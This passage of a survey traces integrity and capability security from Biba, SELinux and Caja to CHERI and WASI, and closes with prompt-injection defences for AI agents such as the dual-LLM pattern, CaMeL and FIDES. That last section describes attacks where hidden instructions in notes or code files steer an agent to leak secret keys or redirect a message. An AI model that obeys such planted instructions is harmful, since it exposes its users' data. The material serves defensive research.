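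The low-water mark also causes self-revocation, in which a process loses access to something it already has open. The Stanford slides show this with a common command, "ps | grep user". Here, ps lists the running processes and pipes the list to grep, which picks out the lines containing "user".

1. A high-level command window starts both programs and creates the pipe, all at the high level.
2. To make its list, ps reads information about a low-level process, so LOMAC lowers it.
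3. When ps tries to send the list, LOMAC refuses, because a low process may not write to a high pipe.

Unix normally checks permission when a program opens a file, so few programs can handle a refusal later. To address this, LOMAC treated programs connected by a pipe as a single job and lowered their integrity levels together.

Revoking access completely is also hard. In 2006, IBM developers proposed SLIM, a Linux module that withdrew a process's write access to its open files when it read something untrusted. *Re: SLIM main patch* (2006), a reply from another developer, pointed out that a process could get around this by mapping a file into memory beforehand or by using memory shared with another process. Linux never adopted SLIM. FreeBSD's version of LOMAC has settings that control whether lowering a process's integrity level also revokes its access to memory-mapped files, according to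 *MAC_LOMAC(4)* (2012).

Stony Brook Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes a later design that refuses access earlier. Its Linux module stops a process from opening a low-integrity file if reading it would make the process lose access it already has. Programs handle a refusal at that point more gracefully, but the user still cannot read the file and keep that access in one process. In *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) blame this kind of restriction for keeping most information-flow techniques out of mainstream systems.

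### Windows keeps half of Biba

Microsoft added integrity levels to Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007. The main levels are low, medium, high and system. By default, Windows enforces Biba's ban on writing up but not its ban on reading down. Most files have medium integrity, and Internet Explorer ran at low integrity, so an attacker who took over the browser could not change the user's documents.

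The attacker could still read most of those documents and send them elsewhere. Windows can also stop low-integrity processes from reading higher-integrity files, but Microsoft left that restriction off for ordinary files. One reason was that malware would be harder to hide if every process could inspect the rest of the system.

Because Windows does not enforce Biba's ban on reading down, a medium-level word processor can open a downloaded document and stay at medium. This is close to Biba's ring policy and has the same weakness against files that exploit a bug in the program that opens them. But it avoids self-revocation, and most old applications kept working. Enforcing the ban would have meant asking users for confirmation much more often. Windows still has integrity levels in 2026, so the half of Biba's model that it enforces is on by default on more desktop computers than any other model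 described so far.

### Fedora's retreat from the strict policy

Fedora Core 2, released in 2004, included SELinux with a strict policy that required rules for every program, including desktop applications. The policy interfered with so much ordinary work during testing that Fedora shipped the release with SELinux switched off. Fedora Core 3, released later that year, introduced a "targeted" policy and turned it on by default. This policy confined a short list of network services, such as the web server, and let almost everything else run without SELinux restrictions. Later releases confined many more services, but not most of the programs that users start themselves.

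Users of the targeted policy got some protection without having to do anything, as long as they kept to the arrangement its authors expected. The administrator who moved a web page did not. The web server reports only that it lacks permission, and the reason is in a separate log. There are three ways to get the page working:

- Reset the file's type, which takes one command if the administrator knows that the type is the problem.
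- Run audit2allow, a tool that turns logged refusals into new allow rules. Here it could produce a rule that lets the web server read every file with the home-directory type.
- Stop SELinux from enforcing anything, which also takes one command.

When SELinux blocks a program, an administrator can find and fix the cause, use audit2allow to generate a rule permitting the blocked action, or switch SELinux off. The first is correct, but instructions for the other two are easier to find. Audit2allow cannot determine whether a refusal came from a wrong label, a missing rule or an attack. Researchers have since tried having AI models write SELinux policies instead. Switching SELinux off became common advice, and some software vendors included it in their installation instructions. It is uncertain how many machines run with SELinux off, but experiments with users help explain why an administrator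 would disable it.

### Six principles for a usable policy

Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, argued that designers had put flexibility ahead of usability. SELinux then had 29 classes of object and hundreds of possible operations, and they called its policy interface "daunting even for security experts". They proposed six principles:

1. Prefer "good enough" security that is easy to use to better security that is hard to use.
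2. Supply a policy as well as a mechanism.
3. State which attackers the system should stop.
4. Design the exceptions carefully.
5. Limit programs only as far as that objective requires.
6. Write policies in terms that administrators already know.

Like LOMAC, their system, UMIP, has two levels and lowers a process that reads from the network. Its main innovation is that nobody has to label the files, because Unix already records who may write to each one. People had been using and correcting those settings for decades. If the settings do not let everyone write to a file, UMIP protects it from low processes.

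UMIP also separates how important a file is from how trustworthy its contents are, which Biba's model combines in a single label. Network services write to the system log, so its contents are untrusted. Biba's model would therefore label the log low-integrity, and an intruder could erase it. UMIP marks the log as contaminated but still protects it.

The sample policy has entries for only 17 programs. One entry lets vsftpd read the password file even after dropping to low integrity. If an attacker exploits a bug in vsftpd to start a command shell, the shell does not inherit that permission. Li and colleagues gave themselves remote superuser access to a test machine, then tried to install two rootkits (tools for hiding an intruder), email out the password file, and alter a user's web pages. UMIP blocked every attempt and slowed most operations by 5 percent or less.

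This is good evidence that a short policy can stop common attacks, but weak evidence that UMIP is usable, because only its designers' research group used it. The group ran file, web and mail services on it for a few months. UMIP never became part of the standard Linux kernel.

### Thirty-nine people write policies

Four years later, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) ran a controlled comparison of SELinux, AppArmor and their own system, FBAC-LSM, reported in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*. They recruited mainly IT students and members of a Linux group and a security association. Of 46 people who started, 39 finished.

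After watching explanatory videos, each participant used all three systems, in random order, to confine two programs. One was the Opera web browser, which had to keep working for browsing, chat and downloads. The other was a Tetris game that the researchers had altered to behave like a Trojan horse by trying to read passwords and change system files.

With SELinux, participants used a graphical tool to make a skeleton policy, ran the program, generated rules from the access denials, edited a file by hand and loaded the result. AppArmor recorded what the program did as it ran, and participants then allowed or denied each action. With FBAC-LSM, participants chose from ready-made descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game" and filled in details such as the download folder.

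| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a policy for Opera into force | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Opera still ran under that policy | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Put a policy for the game into force | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Average time, in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |

In the first two rows combined, about 10 percent of participants ended up with a working confined browser under SELinux, 37 percent under AppArmor and 87 percent under FBAC-LSM. The SELinux totals leave out seven virtual machines that froze at start-up, apparently because of rules the participants had written. The SELinux total for the game is even smaller because a rule in Fedora's own policy conflicted with the task for 22 people. That rule did not protect against the attacks in the test.

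AppArmor was quickest partly because some people clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Of those who enforced an AppArmor policy for the game, 74 percent let it read the file of encrypted passwords and 68 percent gave it unrestricted network access. Those who missed the suspicious behaviour included security professionals and Linux administrators. Learning a policy from a program's actions works only if the program does nothing malicious while those actions are being recorded.

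Schreuders and colleagues had an interest in the result because one of them had created FBAC-LSM, though they did not tell participants this. FBAC-LSM's browser policies were somewhat looser than the AppArmor ones, mainly in network access. Most participants were new to the task, which SELinux's developers had never expected ordinary users to do. The low SELinux scores are therefore weak evidence about Fedora's supplied policy, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to reach the fourth degree of adoption and write their own policies.

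FBAC-LSM did best because experts had already worked out what a browser or a game needs. The system never entered the standard kernel, but Linux distributors moved in the same direction by writing more of the policy themselves. Fedora and Red Hat, for example, supply one general SELinux policy for containers, which are packages that hold an application and everything it needs. SELinux gives each container its own categories, like the ones on military labels, to separate it from other containers. An administrator can run thousands of different applications without writing a rule for any of them, though sharing a directory with a container may still require changing the directory's label.

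As of 2026, most major Linux distributions turn on either SELinux or AppArmor by default. Ubuntu uses AppArmor. openSUSE, on which Schreuders and colleagues had tested AppArmor, made SELinux the default for new installations in 2025. How easy the rules are to write probably matters less to a distributor's choice when the distributor writes most of them.

### Android

Google added SELinux to Android in 2013, at first only to log violations. Android then enforced the policy for a few system services and, starting with Android 5.0 in 2014, for the whole system. SELinux now protects billions of phones, using the same kind of allow rules that most participants in the 2011 test failed to use successfully.

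Google writes the main policy, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware. The policy also forbids certain rules, such as any that would let ordinary apps load code into the kernel, and Google's compatibility tests check that phone makers have complied. Annotation still takes a lot of work, but a few companies do it for everyone else.

App developers write no SELinux rules, because Android assigns downloaded apps to a few types that Google has defined in advance. This was possible because SELinux mostly reinforced restrictions that apps already worked within. Since its first release in 2008, Android had given each app its own user account and private directory, and apps had to go through system services to get data such as contacts. Developers of desktop programs for Fedora, by contrast, could assume that their programs would be able to open any of the user's files.

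Users never see the labels, and on a normal phone they cannot switch SELinux off or write their own policy for it. A separate permission system controls whether a torch app may read the contacts, and SELinux does not stop an app from misusing data that the user has agreed to share.

### Apple's sandbox

Apple built its sandbox, which first appeared on the Mac in 2007, on the framework that FreeBSD's developers had created for modules such as Biba and LOMAC. Every iPhone includes that framework. The Biba and LOMAC modules are still optional in FreeBSD.

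Apple has confined outside developers' iPhone apps since it first allowed them in 2008. Each app gets its own storage, under a policy that Apple writes. A developer whose app needs more access, such as to health records, requests entitlements from a fixed list. As on Android, there were no older apps to accommodate.

The Mac already had decades of software. In 2012 Apple began to require the sandbox for apps in its Mac store, but not for apps that developers sold elsewhere. A sandboxed Mac app can open a document outside its own storage when the user picks it in the "open file" window, which is how the word processor in the Habitat Chronicles example would work. This access was not enough for some programs. In 2014 the software company Panic removed Coda, an editor for web developers, from the store after struggling to make it work under the sandbox rules.

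Apple wrote the sandbox policy and controlled the operating system on both the iPhone and the Mac. The sandbox covers every downloaded app on the iPhone, but in 2026 it is still optional for Mac apps distributed outside the App Store. A vendor-written policy removes most of the annotation work, but it does not make older programs compatible with the rules.

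## Object capabilities in languages, browsers and processors, 1997 to 2026

The Mac's "open file" window gives a sandboxed app access to one document that the user chooses. A programming language can restrict every function in a program the same way. In this object-capability approach, an ordinary reference to an object serves as the capability. It needs no labels, because code can use only the objects that other code has passed to it. But programmers have to pass those objects explicitly, and most existing programs were not written that way.

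### A function that receives one file

In most languages, a function that counts the words in a file takes the file's name:

```
countWords(name):
    file = open(name)
    return number of words in file.read()
```

Any code in the program can call `open` with any name. A malicious version of countWords could therefore open the user's private keys too, and send them out through an equally global network function. An object-capability language has no global `open`, so the caller passes the file itself:

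```
countWords(file):
    return number of words in file.read()
```

This version cannot open a second file, and it has no network object for sending the text. It could still return a wrong count or run forever. If the file object allows writing, the function could also damage the file, so a careful caller passes a small read-only wrapper object instead.

Habitat Chronicles lists three legitimate ways to get a reference to an object: create the object, receive the reference from code that already holds it, or start out with it because your creator supplied it. A language rules out any other way if it meets three conditions:

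- Programs cannot turn a number into a reference. C++ fails here, while Java and other memory-safe languages pass.
- An object can keep its own references private.
- No global function or variable leads to files, the network or shared data that can change.

Many languages already meet the first two conditions, so most of the work is in meeting the third. The word "capability" also means a portion of the superuser's power in Linux and a tag attached to data in CaMeL, the agent defence.

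### E, Joe-E and Midori

Electric Communities developed the language E in 1997, according to a history of the field by tvcutsem (2022). The company wanted to build a virtual world that ran on many people's machines and let users add their own objects. Its developers tested their ideas on an imaginary fantasy game next door to an online stock exchange, where a dwarf's axe had to be able to cut off heads in the game but not on the trading floor. Customers did not want such worlds enough to pay for them, and the company moved into other businesses. Its programmers kept their coding habits and found that more of their code worked the first time, though they did not measure this.

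Joe-E, by Adrian Mettler, is a subset of Java that meets all three conditions. Ordinary Java fails the third because any code can create a FileInputStream, which opens a file by name. Joe-E comes with a version of Java's standard library that leaves out such features, and a tool that checks whether a program follows Joe-E's rules. New programs can gather their file and network access into the code that runs at start-up, but existing Java libraries use the forbidden features freely and would need rewriting.

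Microsoft's Midori applied the approach to an entire operating system. Duffy, who worked on it, explains that a program listed the objects it needed in a manifest, and the system passed the approved ones to the program's main function. A program had to ask for a Clock object even to read the time. Midori also banned global variables that could change, because a file-system object stored in one would have been available to all of a program's code.

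Developers needed time to learn this style. For example, a stopwatch needs access to the clock, and they had to decide whether to pass the clock in at every start or build it into the stopwatch once. The second choice is tidier, but it lets anyone who receives the stopwatch read the time. For a hypothetical component that needs 15 capabilities, Duffy recommends grouping related ones into separate objects. In practice, "big bags" of capabilities often grew, which could give code more authority than it used.

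Microsoft ended Midori without releasing it. Duffy says the system got little real-world exposure and that the team had barely explored how users would decide what to allow. The team set up a few decoy machines and knew of no break-ins, but this is weak evidence of security because few attackers had heard of Midori.

### Caja and the browser's document model

Google's Caja project brought object capabilities to far more people. It began with the problem of gadgets, small programs by outside authors that website operators wanted to show on the same page as a user's mail. A browser gives every script on a page access to the entire page, so a malicious gadget could read the mail.

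J. Nagra explained how Caja worked at a 2011 summit of OWASP, a web security organisation. Caja first restricted JavaScript to a subset with no global authority, then gave each gadget selected functions and part of the page. The website's own server or tools translated the gadget into this subset, and rejected it if the translation could not make it safe.

When Yahoo adopted Caja for My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail in December 2008, Ben Laurie of Google remarked that Caja had suddenly gained 275 million users (quoted in Willison, 2008). That number counts everyone who used those services, many of whom may never have opened a gadget, but they got the protection by default and did not have to understand it.

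The hard part was the document object model (DOM), through which scripts read and change a page. Each element holds a reference to the document that contains it. If a website gives a gadget one empty box to draw in, the gadget can follow that reference to the document and from there to the mail. Caja therefore had to wrap every DOM object and check each call. West (2008), in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, accepted that this was necessary but objected that gadgets no longer worked at all without JavaScript.

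Wrappers also missed leaks that involved no forbidden reference. Waldemar (2009), in *SES meeting notes*, records one that reveals which sites a person has visited, even in a browser that refuses to answer that question directly:

1. The gadget sets a style that makes visited links 100 units tall.
2. It places a link to some website on the page, with another element below it.
3. It asks for the position of the lower element. If that element has moved down, the person has visited the site.

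The gadget has permission to do all of these things. The leak is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, and capabilities control which objects code can use, not what it can infer from them. Microsoft was building a similar product, Web Sandbox, whose source code of about 300 kilobytes consisted almost entirely of rules for DOM calls and imitations of them.

Browser makers kept adding features, and each one could open a new security hole. An advisory of November 2017, listed in Google Groups' *Google Caja Discuss*, covered new language features that gave scripts another way to execute code. Google's *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (2019) calls a flaw in how Caja renamed HTML tags "a complete breach of the Caja DOM sandbox". The flaw did not affect websites that gave guest code no access to the DOM.

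Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021, explaining that nobody had kept it up to date with research on web security and that its engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. By then browsers had a cruder alternative, the sandboxed frame, which isolates outside code in a separate document. Browser makers maintain that barrier, so a new DOM feature does not require a new wrapper.

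Part of Caja survived in JavaScript. In the recollection *Google Caja*, team member ihab attributes Object.freeze, a standard function that stops code from altering an object, to Mark Miller's advocacy.

### Capsicum's changes, line by line

In 2010 Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented *Capsicum*, which adds capabilities to FreeBSD without replacing its existing interfaces. A program starts normally, opens what it needs, and then calls `cap_enter` to switch to capability mode. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave this mode. They cannot open files by their full path, contact new network addresses or refer to other processes by number. They can use only the file descriptors they already hold or later receive.

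Capsicum also limits what a program can do with each descriptor. In ordinary Unix, a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Capsicum attaches a list of allowed operations to the descriptor, chosen from about 60. A descriptor for a directory lets the program open files inside that directory but not outside it.

The team converted four programs:

| Program | What it does | Lines added or changed |
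|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | displays network traffic | 2, or about 10 with narrower descriptors |
| dhclient | obtains a network address | 2 |
| gzip | compresses files | 409, about 16 percent of its source code |
| Chromium | web browser | about 100, out of 4.3 million |

The programs' existing structure explains most of the difference. Tcpdump opens its source of traffic and then reads from it in a loop, so the team could insert the switch just before the loop. Dhclient and Chromium already ran their risky parts as separate processes. The team had to split gzip into one process that opens files and another that compresses them, and add code to pass messages between the two.

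Even the short changes caused unexpected problems. Tcpdump looks up computer names only when it first needs to display one, and by then it could no longer open the configuration file for lookups, so the team had to switch it to a separate lookup service. The team also found that the converted gzip had seemed faster than the original because the compressing process never received the user's chosen compression level, a mistake the compiler had not detected.

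Chromium used a different sandbox on each system, so Watson and colleagues could roughly compare how much code each one needed. The Windows version took 22,350 lines, mostly to forward blocked requests to a trusted process. Two Linux versions took 11,301 and 605 lines, the Mac version 560, an SELinux policy 200 and the Capsicum version 100. Watson and colleagues designed Capsicum themselves, and the sandboxes do not all give the same protection. They also acknowledge that 100 lines were enough only because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes.

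FreeBSD has included Capsicum in its standard kernel since 2014, and its developers have converted many of the system's own tools to use it. Authors of other programs decide for themselves whether to call `cap_enter`.

### CloudABI makes capability mode compulsory

Ed Schouten's CloudABI was based on Capsicum but made capability mode mandatory from a program's first instruction. The documentation on Docs.rs gives the example of a web server that starts with two descriptors, one for incoming connections and one for the directory of pages. The server can only serve those pages, so an administrator could safely run one from an unknown author.

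Programmers who convert a program to Capsicum may discover a forbidden call only when a user triggers it, as happened with tcpdump. CloudABI removed such calls from the programming library. The FreeBSD Foundation's *Whats Going on With CloudABI* (2017) says this greatly reduced the effort of porting, because the compiler listed every place that needed work. But programmers still had to port each program and every library it used, and users gained nothing until that was finished.

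CloudABI never got enough traction to be sustainable, according to the project's page from Schouten's company Nuxi, which calls it "an awesome experiment". FreeBSD's developers removed it from the main system in September 2021. One of them wrote in the review, *Drop cloudabi* (kib, 2021), that keeping it had no value and was an ongoing burden. The add-on package of CloudABI compilers expired in November 2024, according to FreshPorts' *cloudabi-toolchain* (2015).

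### seL4 and Fuchsia

Two newer operating systems use capabilities throughout, as KeyKOS and EROS did. One is seL4, a very small kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. In 2017 Habitat Chronicles described it as beginning to gain use in military avionics, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has since built it into its cars' operating system. Makers of such equipment choose all the software that runs on it, often already compile that software on a different computer, and may value reliability above cost.

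seL4 can also run a complete copy of Linux in a virtual machine. Old programs then work unchanged, and an attacker who takes over that Linux cannot reach whatever else runs on the machine. Inside the copy, though, they keep their ambient authority. Norm Hardy joked that the last piece of software anyone writes for a secure capability system is always the Unix virtualization layer.

In 2021 Google began installing its Fuchsia operating system on Nest Hub smart displays that people already owned, replacing the existing software. Google had written the displays' interface itself, so it did not have to persuade outside developers to port anything. By 2025 these displays were still Fuchsia's only large consumer deployment, and Google's phones still ran Android.

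### WebAssembly's system interface

CloudABI's ideas spread further through WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers and servers can run safely. On its own, a WebAssembly program can only compute. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, gives it access to files, clocks and networks. CloudABI inspired WASI's design, according to Nuxi's page. According to WASI.dev's *Introduction*, a program starts with no ambient authority and has only the access that its host, the software that runs it, explicitly grants.

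Old code is easier to port to WASI than it was to CloudABI. A programmer can often just recompile a C program that opens files by name, because a supporting library matches each name to a directory the host has granted. Every function in the program can then use that directory, so WASI confines the program as a whole but does not by itself confine individual functions such as countWords.

WASI is in production use at companies such as Fastly, a hosting company that runs its customers' code with it, and at least nine runtimes support it. But the standard is still changing. Version 0.3.0 came out on 11 June 2026, according to WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3*, and most programming tools WASI.dev lists still targeted version 0.2. In March 2026, Python's maintainers had not yet turned on network connections under WASI because they were skipping 0.2 and waiting for 0.3 and for threads, which let a program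 do several things at once, according to snarky.ca's *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026).

WASIX, an extension from the company Wasmer, is for developers who do not want to wait or rewrite their programs. It adds more of the Unix functions that existing programs expect, so that tools such as bash and git can run. Linden proposed imitating existing systems in the same way on capability computers in 1976.

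### Hardened JavaScript

Some of Caja's developers later worked on hardened JavaScript, which freezes the language's built-in objects and runs code in compartments without the usual global powers. MetaMask, a browser wallet, and Agoric, a company that runs contracts on a blockchain, use it in production, according to Endo, the project that maintains it.

A cryptocurrency wallet such as MetaMask contains hundreds of packages by outside authors. If an attacker slips malicious code into an update of one of them, ordinary JavaScript lets that code read the owner's keys and send them away. MetaMask cannot ask every author to rewrite their package in capability style, so it uses LavaMoat, a tool that works out which powers each package appears to need, such as network access, and writes a policy for a person to review. LavaMoat then enforces the policy while the wallet runs. If an update to a date-formatting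 package added code that uses the network, the policy would need a new entry, which a reviewer could question.

Hardened JavaScript does not try to make the DOM safe, which was Caja's largest task. A package that needs the page can receive the real document object, which gives it access to everything on the page. This suits a wallet, where most packages never touch the page, better than it would have suited Yahoo's gadgets.

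### CHERI processors

CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, puts capabilities back into hardware. It replaces each pointer, the number a C program uses to refer to memory, with a tagged capability that also records how much memory the program may use and for what. If a program tries to use a capability for a 100-byte buffer to read byte 101, the processor stops it, whereas an ordinary processor would allow the read, which could expose a password.

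The compiler makes nearly all the changes. In 2021 Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson reported on an attempt to port a desktop system of about 6 million lines of C and C++ to CHERI. One engineer did it in about three months and changed 0.026 percent of the lines, or roughly 1,560. This figure covers only memory protection, and the researchers tested the result only lightly. Dividing a program into compartments that cannot harm each other is separate work. Where nobody has already split the program, gzip's 16 percent is a better guide to the effort required.

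No mainstream phone, laptop or server processor includes CHERI yet, although porting software to it takes little work. Its users therefore need new hardware, as Plessey's and IBM's customers did. Arm made a test processor, Morello, and distributed it to researchers from 2022, but did not sell it as a product. Commercial work has concentrated on small embedded chips, such as those from SCI Semiconductor.

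The software also needs more than one version of some code. Metzger and Davis (2026) found in *Portable CHERI OS APIs* that the CHERI versions of FreeBSD and Linux report capability errors differently, which makes programs harder to port and maintain. They have started a common set of tests and want an extension to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. Stark notes that CHERI relies on every component that handles capabilities to respect the tags, but a chip may contain a graphics or network unit from a supplier that the chip's maker does not trust. Stark's group puts a separate checker around such units.

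### Production software in 2024

Hardware and operating systems can enforce a boundary in a program, but someone has to decide where it goes. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 research works on splitting programs into parts with limited privileges and compared them with 61 programs in actual use.

They searched 1,520 applications from Debian, a version of Linux, each with more than 1,000 installations. Fewer than 56, or under 4 percent, were split in this way. They searched for keywords in the source code, so they may have missed some, and they did not count sandboxes around whole programs, such as those on phones. Most of the split programs came from academics or security specialists, and OpenBSD's developers alone accounted for more than 40.

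Nearly all the programs had only two or three parts, and in 60 of the 61 cases developers had found and maintained the boundaries by hand. The exception was Firefox, which isolates some of its libraries with RLBox, a tool from university research. RLBox systematically copies and checks the data crossing a boundary, using the data's types. Researchers had built many other tools to automate the work, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found that none could automatically split a program by user or connection, as web servers do.

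More of these programs were split after they were written than were designed that way, so restructuring old code is feasible for people with the time and skill. In OpenSSH, the split limited the damage from flaws that would otherwise have let attackers run code with full privileges. But the boundaries had bugs too, and researchers found ways to use one part of OpenSSH, Firefox or Chrome as a confused deputy for another.

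A program that has already been split still needs work before it can use newer protection. Most of the 61 use the Unix call `fork`, which starts a second process with a copy of all the first one's data. To move OpenSSH to a mechanism that works within a single process, programmers would have to find out which data the unprivileged part uses and copy that data explicitly.

### Who pays for the restructuring?

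These cases suggest that capabilities spread when a platform's owner does the work of adopting them, and fail to spread when each application's author has to restructure code. Fuchsia and CloudABI fit this pattern best. Google did all the work of moving its displays to Fuchsia and delivered it as an update, while Schouten depended on hundreds of other authors to port their programs to CloudABI. Capsicum and MetaMask also fit, because FreeBSD's developers converted their own tools and MetaMask did work that package authors would not have done.

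Midori is an exception because Microsoft controlled the language, the operating system and the applications, and paid for all of them, but never shipped the system. An owner also needs a reason to replace what it already sells. Caja shows that the owner must keep paying for maintenance too. Google and Yahoo spared users any effort, but the DOM kept growing, and Caja's protection weakened once Google stopped maintaining it.

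Some application developers have restructured code without a platform owner's help. The mail servers qmail, Postfix and Dovecot, for example, all separate their parts. Their developers expected attacks because mail servers accept data from any stranger on the internet. Developers of less exposed programs have had little reason to separate theirs.

The amount of restructuring matters as well as who does it. Converting tcpdump took only two lines of code because it already opened everything it needed before it touched untrusted data. A program that decides what to open while reading that data cannot give up its authority so early.

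## Agent defences that reuse these models, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent cannot give up its authority before reading untrusted data, as tcpdump does, because it decides what to open while it reads. If a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, the agent has to find Bob's address and the document's name in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit those notes can leave instructions for the agent there. Since 2023, designers have tried to limit the damage such instructions can do with rules and labels taken from the older security models.

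### Why the check sits outside the model

Many defences train or prompt the model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that such training and prompting cannot be enough. Persistent attackers have repeatedly got past the markers meant to separate trusted from untrusted text. An operating system does not rely on programs to behave well, and the paper proposes treating the model the same way, by placing a reference monitor between it and its tools. The monitor would block forbidden actions whether an attacker or the model's own mistake caused them.

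The monitor has to cover every route by which data can leave. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran the network command `ping` without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it gave to `ping`. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

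Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks still fails, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. But recent models resist known attacks well. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested four of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With policy checks switched off, all four models resisted all 105 Slack attacks. This weakens the case for a defence that makes agents much less useful, but those attacks were fixed in advance and already public. OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

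The main defences reuse different parts of the older work:

| Defence | Designer | Older model | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern, 2023 | Simon Willison | privilege separation, as in OpenSSH | which model reads untrusted text |
| CaMeL, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Denning's flow labels, with permitted readers as in Myers and Liskov's | which values a tool may receive |
| FIDES, 2025 | Microsoft | Denning's joins and Biba's low-water mark | which tools may run after the agent has read something |
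| Progent, 2025 | University of California, Berkeley, and others | allow rules, as in SELinux | which tools a task may use, and with what arguments |

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

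1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, the only model that reads the instruction cannot carry it out. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's output only when ordinary code can verify it, for example when the output must be one of a fixed set of categories.

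The pattern has no labels. Untrusted text cannot choose which tools run, provided the controller never passes that text to the privileged model. Willison published no measurements and called the solution "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both implement the pattern.

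"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes a gap in the dual-LLM pattern. When the user asks the agent to send Bob his document, the privileged model can plan every step correctly, but the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the notes. An instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

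### CaMeL's tags

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads any outside data. Willison gives an example of such a program, slightly shortened here:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to every value. The email comes from outside, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. The address gets the same tag because the program derived it from the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. Here the policy allows `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted, so CaMeL asks the user about an unknown address. This resembles Perl's taint mode, but CaMeL's tags also record who may read the value.

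CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they differ from object capabilities. A tag describes a value and grants no permission. A program that has Bob's address can't write to him unless the policy for `send_email` accepts that address. An object capability is itself the permission. A program given an object that can only send messages to Bob can write to him without a policy check, and can't write to anyone else.

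The object would stop an attacker from redirecting the message, but it would send Bob any text, including the user's medical records. CaMeL can block those records if their tags do not list Bob as a reader, but someone must write a correct policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's guarantees depend on these separate policies, whereas a lattice applies one flow rule everywhere.

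The CaMeL paper claims strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, and says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but it doesn't prove a theorem to support the guarantees. Besides the leak through branches that do not run, Garby and colleagues found another in the code around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, ordinary Python code tries again without tracking what the failure revealed. If the block depends on a secret, each attempt can leak one bit, and an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can recover the entire secret. Garby and colleagues also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Readers can therefore learn little from a CaMeL benchmark score unless they know whether the checks were on.

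### FIDES and the label on the conversation

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that combines the two files.

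FIDES checks up to two rules before a tool call, depending on the tool:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to call the tool is trusted. The policy can require trusted arguments too.
- A tool may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is on the data's list of readers.

An ordinary agent puts everything it reads into one conversation, so the conversation carries the join of all the labels. Once the agent reads an email from a stranger, the conversation stays untrusted and the agent can no longer make payments. Biba's low-water mark policy has the same effect on a process.

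When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation, FIDES prevents this drop by storing the result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can still read trusted results, such as the date of a bank transaction. It can also forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, because the decision to send them depends only on the user's request.

Other tasks depend on the content of the emails. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any email requests a meeting. The main model can use a quarantined model to check for a request, with the answer limited to yes or no. The answer comes from untrusted text, but it carries only one bit, so a policy may allow it. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details, which go straight to the calendar. An attacker can't make the agent do anything except create an event, but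 can choose the event's date and guests.

Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

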